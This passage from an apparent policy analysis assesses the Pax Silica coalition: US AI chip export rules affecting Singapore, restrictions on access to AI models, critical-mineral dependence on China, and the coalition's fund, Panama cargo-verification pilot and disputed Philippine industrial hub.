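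The exemptions depend on where a company is headquartered, what it uses the computing power for and how much it supplies. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor its list of the main changes mentions Pax Silica or any preference for members. Singapore has the same license requirement as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which have not joined. Companies in Singapore, like those in China, now need an American license to buy an H200.

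BIS can defend this. Singapore is a trading hub, and signing a non-binding declaration does not stop anyone from moving servers through its port or renting them to a shell company. The agency also needs a way to stop the trade without waiting for every government in the region to act. But if the risk of diversion outweighs membership even for a founding member, membership gives a government no assurance of access to chips.

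According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, has a limited formal role in what comes next. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Commerce could add another Pax Silica member without consulting State. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls.

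Singapore has responded by offering cooperation and asking for better terms. In a joint statement on November 16, two ministries said they were in touch with American authorities about the rule's scope and were exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies". *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore. By November 18, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

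Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The complaint matters because Washington is penalizing Singapore for a risk that the two governments could reduce only by sharing information.

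Helberg's comments about Singapore have been more favorable than the rule's treatment of it. On December 1, he praised the country's cooperation on export rules and suggested that it could shape the standard for trusted AI data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If that standard led to an exemption for approved Singaporean operators, the coalition would have helped a member get chips. Relief for Singapore before the four non-members on the list would suggest that membership helps, though Singapore's offer of inspections might explain the result better.

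### When Washington cut off access to models

Washington can withhold AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, a temporary order barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That same month, at the second Pax Silica summit, American officials were encouraging other governments to adopt American AI.

The ordinary export rules gave foreign customers little reason to expect the order. As Wiley explains, BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it. The order showed that a government relying on a hosted model also has to consider that Washington might depart from its usual practice.

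Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points out that this dependence differs from reliance on a physical product because access to a model can end at once and a country cannot stockpile it. A government that fears losing supplies can stockpile minerals or buy chips early. The chips it has installed will keep working, although American rules still restrict how it uses them. A ministry that runs its services on a hosted model has no such reserve. It could keep an open-weight model as a backup, but it would need its own computing power and would lose some quality if the closed models were better.

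The policy analyst Anton Leicht also finds Pax Silica thin, but he favors closer integration that would make each side need the other. If American companies could not build their chips or data centers without an ally's products, Washington would have a reason to hesitate before cutting that ally off.

The two arguments are compatible, and together they suggest that the bargain is better for some members than for others. South Korea could withhold memory chips and Japan could withhold specialty chemicals, but a member that mostly buys AI services has much less protection. Mutual need also offers little protection against small disruptions, because a government can hardly stop memory exports over a brief suspension of one company's models. A promise of notice or continued service would help more in such cases, but the Declaration contains neither.

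### Europe and the Dutch machines

The European debate also centers on dependence. The European Commission has had an executive vice-president responsible for "tech sovereignty" since December 2024, and in June 2026 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Supporters of European autonomy want the EU to have its own cloud services, chips and models, so that a decision in Washington cannot interrupt European public services. The case for joining is that Europe will need American chips for years whatever it builds, and is better off with a say in how the supply chain develops.

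The Commission's signature also has limited effect on export controls, because national governments decide on individual licenses under the EU's common rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. If the United States wants a European company to stop selling something to China, it has to persuade that company's government.

The most important such company is ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, after talks with Washington and Tokyo, it also began requiring licenses for some less advanced models. ASML continued to sell older machines to Chinese customers, and the Dutch have argued since then over how much further to go. Tighter controls would slow China's chip industry but also reduce ASML's sales, invite Chinese retaliation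 and give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own machines.

Dutch policy shows that an ally will align its export controls with American ones when Washington presses hard enough and the ally sees its own security interest in doing so. But it is poor evidence that Pax Silica brings about such alignment, because the Netherlands took the main steps before the coalition existed and has probably not signed the Declaration. The Declaration also leaves signatories free to keep looser controls than Washington's.

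Pax Silica does not yet meet the access condition. Japan and South Korea could buy most American chips without a license before they joined, Qatar got its chips through a bilateral agreement, and Singapore's access worsened while it was a member. The coalition instead offers regular contact with American officials, and the talks with Singapore will show whether that contact can change a licensing decision.

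## Critical minerals and the coalition's own projects

Much of the hardware in the AI stack contains metals that China mines or refines. Pax Silica meets the supply condition if it brings minerals, industrial sites or money to the stack.

### Why AI hardware depends on China

Gallium is used in the chips that convert electricity for server racks and in the lasers that carry data between servers. Producers recover it in small amounts while refining bauxite for aluminum. China, which has the largest aluminum industry, produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium.

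Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the magnets in hard drives and cooling fans and into the powders that polish silicon wafers. China mines about 70% of them and refines about 90%. It refines a larger share than it mines because some countries with their own mines send the material to China for refining, so opening a mine elsewhere does not by itself end dependence on China.

China has used this position to restrict exports. In August 2023, it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, a metal used in optical fiber. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024 and began requiring licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025. That October, it announced rules that would have covered foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, much as the American Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign-made chips.

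A truce followed within weeks. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. ExecutiveGov's *US, China Reach Trade & Economic Deal* explains that China would do this partly by issuing general licenses for rare earths, gallium, antimony and other minerals. But Beijing can withdraw those licenses, and it suspended the October rules for only one year, so the relief depends on the two governments renewing their truce.

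### Mineral agreements beside the coalition

*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* reports that Assistant Secretary of State Caleb Orr told a hearing the United States had concluded more than 28 bilateral critical-mineral agreements by July 2026. Orr said the agreements include commitments to protect American investors and the rule of law for American companies. They also give Washington a basis for helping partners map their resources and open them to American investment.

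The framework that the United States and Australia signed in October 2025 combines the main financial tools. Each government aimed to provide at least $1 billion in financing within six months. They also planned price floors and offtake agreements, in which a customer commits in advance to buy a project's output. Price support matters because Chinese producers can expand output until prices fall below what a new refinery needs to repay its loans, even if those loans are cheap.

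Trump signed an agreement with Japan in Tokyo in October 2025, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Drives Forward Billions in Investments from Japan* (2025). *Trump Strikes Gold With New Trade and Critical Mineral Pacts in Asia* (2025), from the conservative site Legal Insurrection, reported that the agreement creates a "Rapid Response Group" to coordinate emergency deliveries and commits both countries to faster permits. The two governments also said they would explore joint stockpiling. Axios' *These are the countries where Trump pushed deals for rare earth minerals* (2025) reported that Cambodia's mineral commitments are part of a broader trade agreement that allows American investment in exploration and mining. Kazakhstan's deal is nominally worth $1.2 billion but is unenforceable.

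All of these partners except Cambodia are now in Pax Silica, but the coalition cannot have produced the four deals because they came before its launch.

The State Department also backs a separate minerals forum called FORGE, formerly the Minerals Security Partnership, whose members want to reduce their reliance on China. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio hosted 55 foreign delegations at a critical-minerals meeting, more than twice the number of countries that have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) says that Washington has planned a preferential trade bloc for critical minerals and treats it as separate from its work on AI supply chains.

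The mineral agreements are separate from Pax Silica, but the two efforts overlap in places. Orr's bureau helps run one of the coalition's projects, and the State Department said that the Philippines' entry into the coalition built on an existing US-Philippines Critical Minerals Framework, according to The Tribune's *US, Philippines to build 4000-acre economic security zone in Luzon*.

In August 2026, Trump announced more than $2 billion in mining and related projects, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Billions in New Deals and Investments* (2026). The Department of War is funding some of them, including through an $85 million investment to secure bauxite for heat-resistant materials.

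### The $250 million fund

Pax Silica has three main projects of its own. None has a publicly confirmed payment behind it.

| Project | Proposed | Committed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in US foreign assistance | No confirmed total | No confirmed total |
| AI Assistance Project, starting in Panama | Up to $50 million, drawn from the fund | No confirmed award by November 17, 2026 | None confirmed |
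| Industrial hub at New Clark City, Philippines | Private investment, with no agreed total | Land earmarked, but framework unsigned | No reported construction |

The State Department announced on March 26, 2026, that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million, according to LatestLY's *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The money would support mining, mineral processing, infrastructure and manufacturing for semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times searched public records but could not establish how much of the money Congress had appropriated, or how much the department had legally committed or paid out.

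American officials present the sum as seed money. Techstrong.it's *Trump administration eyes $4 trillion global investment fund to shield supply chains* describes a voluntary consortium of private and sovereign investors that the US government would administer. The United States would contribute one dollar for every $16,000 in the consortium, so the fund's effect depends almost entirely on whether the other investors put money into actual projects. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three Pax Silica members have made funding commitments through their sovereign wealth funds. If that money builds a mine or a refinery, the coalition can more credibly claim to have added supply.

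### Checking cargo in Panama

The AI Assistance Project would build a system for verifying where AI-related goods come from and who has handled them. Under the US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, a call for applications from American companies, nonprofits and universities, a shipment of servers through Panama might go through these steps:

1. The shipper submits customs filings and cargo manifests, and can add commercial invoices.
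2. AI software checks the data for anomalies and gives the shipment a risk score.
3. For preclearance, AI models compare X-ray images and photographs with the declared contents, looking for the wrong goods, quantities or density.
4. Goods that pass can qualify for a register of trusted shippers and a customs "Fast Lane".
5. A cryptographically signed log records who has custody of the goods until they reach the destination port.

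The State Department wants to extend the system to other countries if the pilot works. Helberg said he chose Panama after visiting in May, and because its government was interested, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal.

The department announced the competition on August 12, closed it on August 20 and planned to start work on September 30. By November 17, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to verify that anyone had won or that work had started. The government's public grants listing showed estimated funding of $0, though this could be a clerical discrepancy.

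A working system could make it easier to identify trusted minerals and harder to divert chips. It would not produce any minerals, and some of its benefits would depend on customs agencies agreeing to use it. Bureaucracy Times also raises questions about who could see the shipping data, how companies would correct errors, and what would happen to those left off the trusted list.

In the call for applications, the State Department also wrote that the Pax Silica Fund supports work that advances the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320, which established the exports program. The Declaration contains no such link, so the department's statement strengthens the case that Pax Silica has a mandate to help spread American AI. The project itself, however, would move and verify goods and would not sell AI packages.

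### The Philippine hub

The coalition's most ambitious project is a 4,000-acre (1,620-hectare) industrial zone in New Clark City, a government development on former US military land about 100 kilometers north of Manila. American and Philippine officials announced it when the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026. The zone would process nickel, cobalt and copper and package semiconductors, according to the Daily Tribune's *US eyes first Pax Silica industrial hub in New Clark City* (2026).

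The Philippines exports much of its mineral output unprocessed. Villanueva reports in *Pax Silica AI hub to start development in 3-5 years* that Ceferino Rodolfo, the trade undersecretary who signed the Declaration, wants to keep more of the minerals' value in the country and move its chip industry into more advanced work.

The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a Philippine state agency, would keep ownership of the land. The United States would be the master lessee and develop roads, utilities and other infrastructure, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US economic security zone eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (2026). BCDA president Joshua Bingcang told the Inquirer that his agency, not an American one, would approve the companies that move in. He was responding to a report that the United States would "administer" the site.

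In May, Helberg and Philippine officials unveiled a marker at the site. At least 10 companies had expressed interest, and the two governments had two years to negotiate terms, according to Context.ph's *Philippine, US forge multi-billion AI hub deal*. Officials hoped to break ground and start operations before the end of 2028.

Progress since then has been slow. At a Senate hearing on August 14, officials said that investors had not submitted a development plan and that the BCDA had not finished consulting local communities, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026). Bingcang has since described a first phase of about 500 hectares in three to five years and full operation within 30 years. Hilotin reported in *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list* (2026) that the Philippines was still courting investors in late September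 and hoped to attract Apple, Nvidia and TSMC.

The US State Department had hoped to sign the framework agreement during President Trump's November visit to Manila, Bingcang said in July. But Trump and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met without signing it, and Marcos said Pax Silica was not on the agenda (Docot, 2026, *Marcos: Pax Silica signing not part of Trump's visit agenda*). The hub still has no signed framework, and the marker is the only structure officials are known to have put up for it.

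### The dispute over American law

Philippine officials and Helberg disagree about what Washington asked for. In May, Bingcang said the United States had proposed putting the zone under American law and giving American personnel diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Rodolfo stressed that the proposed framework was "based on Philippine laws", according to tfa.ph's *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*. According to the South China Morning Post, Helberg called reports of an immunity request "patently untrue". He said Washington wanted legal certainty for investors.

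The two sides may be describing the same proposal in different terms. During the site visit, Helberg said that people investing billions needed assurance that their projects would outlast the current governments. Special legal rules might provide that assurance, and Philippine officials could reasonably see them as a loss of jurisdiction. But Bingcang specifically described immunity, and Helberg responded with a flat denial, so wording may not explain the whole disagreement. Without the text of the American proposal, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The episode shows that Manila can refuse terms it dislikes while staying in the coalition and continuing to negotiate.

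### Objections from farmers and environmental groups

Farmers' organizations have called the zone a "massive sellout" of Philippine land and minerals. *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026), by the Philippine advocacy group Center for Environmental Concerns, argues that the damage would extend well beyond the site. Demand for minerals could increase mining, and new industry could displace farmers and Indigenous people and strain water and power supplies. Chip factories need ultrapure water and produce chemically contaminated wastewater, so the group wants a nationwide assessment that covers the whole supply chain.

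About 1,000 Aeta, an Indigenous people, live in the project area, according to an AFP report cited in *The bill for Manila’s Pax Silica ‘development’ is far from settled* (Liu, 2026). The article also repeats Philippine media estimates that the zone would need about 130 million liters of water a day and 3 gigawatts of power. It appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and China has an interest in the project failing. The estimates are also hard to check because investors have not said what they would build.

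The government has answered some of these points. Bingcang says the zone will host only smaller data centers for its own chip companies, not large ones for global clients. The BCDA says it has permanently reserved 60% of New Clark City for green space. Rodolfo says the foreign companies would have to cover the social costs of their operations, without Philippine subsidies. The limit on data centers would reduce the demand for electricity, but it does not address mining or industrial wastewater. The government also cannot say much about displacement until it finishes the consultations.

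The critics also doubt the economic benefits. IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, warns of a foreign-owned enclave that would not build up Filipino industry (Geronimo, 2026, *Pax Silica may bring billions, but not Filipino industries, IBON says*). The government promises good jobs, and the Philippine ambassador in Washington suggested there could be as many as 300,000 by 2027 (Oliquino, 2026, *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos*). That date is implausible now that the BCDA expects even the first phase to take three to five years.

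The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* argues that the risk of "a glorified mineral concession" is a reason for Manila to bargain hard for firmer commitments on technology transfer, local hiring and training, and a path from mineral processing to electronics. The unsigned framework is the obvious place for such terms.

Opponents protested in Manila before Trump's visit. Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people took part and said that police detained at least 245 of them, according to Docot. A police spokesman defended the arrest of nine protesters who had tried to march to the site of a regional summit.

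### Three requirements for success

The Atlantic Council argues that Pax Silica should add incentives to process minerals in the countries that mine them, a strategy for skilled workers, and common standards that make AI products easier to sell across borders.

The coalition has come closest to following the Atlantic Council's advice in mineral processing. The council wants a dedicated fund for refineries in mineral-producing countries, and both the Pax Silica Fund and the Philippine hub aim to support processing. The Philippine plans center on nickel, cobalt and copper, so even a finished hub might do little about gallium and rare earths, where China's hold is strongest. The council also criticized the coalition for leaving out too many mineral producers, but Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan have since joined, which reduces that problem.

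The Atlantic Council proposes an agreement that would let engineers and technicians move easily among member countries, along with shared training and recognition of qualifications. The Panama project includes a much smaller effort to train customs and port staff to use its software. The Philippine hub would need many skilled workers, but its backers have so far said more about the number of jobs than about how to train people for them.

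The Panama project could eventually create a shared way to certify cargo. That would help shipping, but the Atlantic Council is mainly concerned with the rules AI products have to meet in different markets. Even for cargo, the State Department has left applicants to propose their own technical standard for connecting the new system to existing ones.

Pax Silica therefore does not yet meet the supply condition. It has a site in the Philippines, a pilot planned for Panama and some interested investors, but it has not brought a mine, refinery or factory into operation. A first confirmed award from the fund or a signed framework for New Clark City would be real progress, though minerals from the hub would still be years away.
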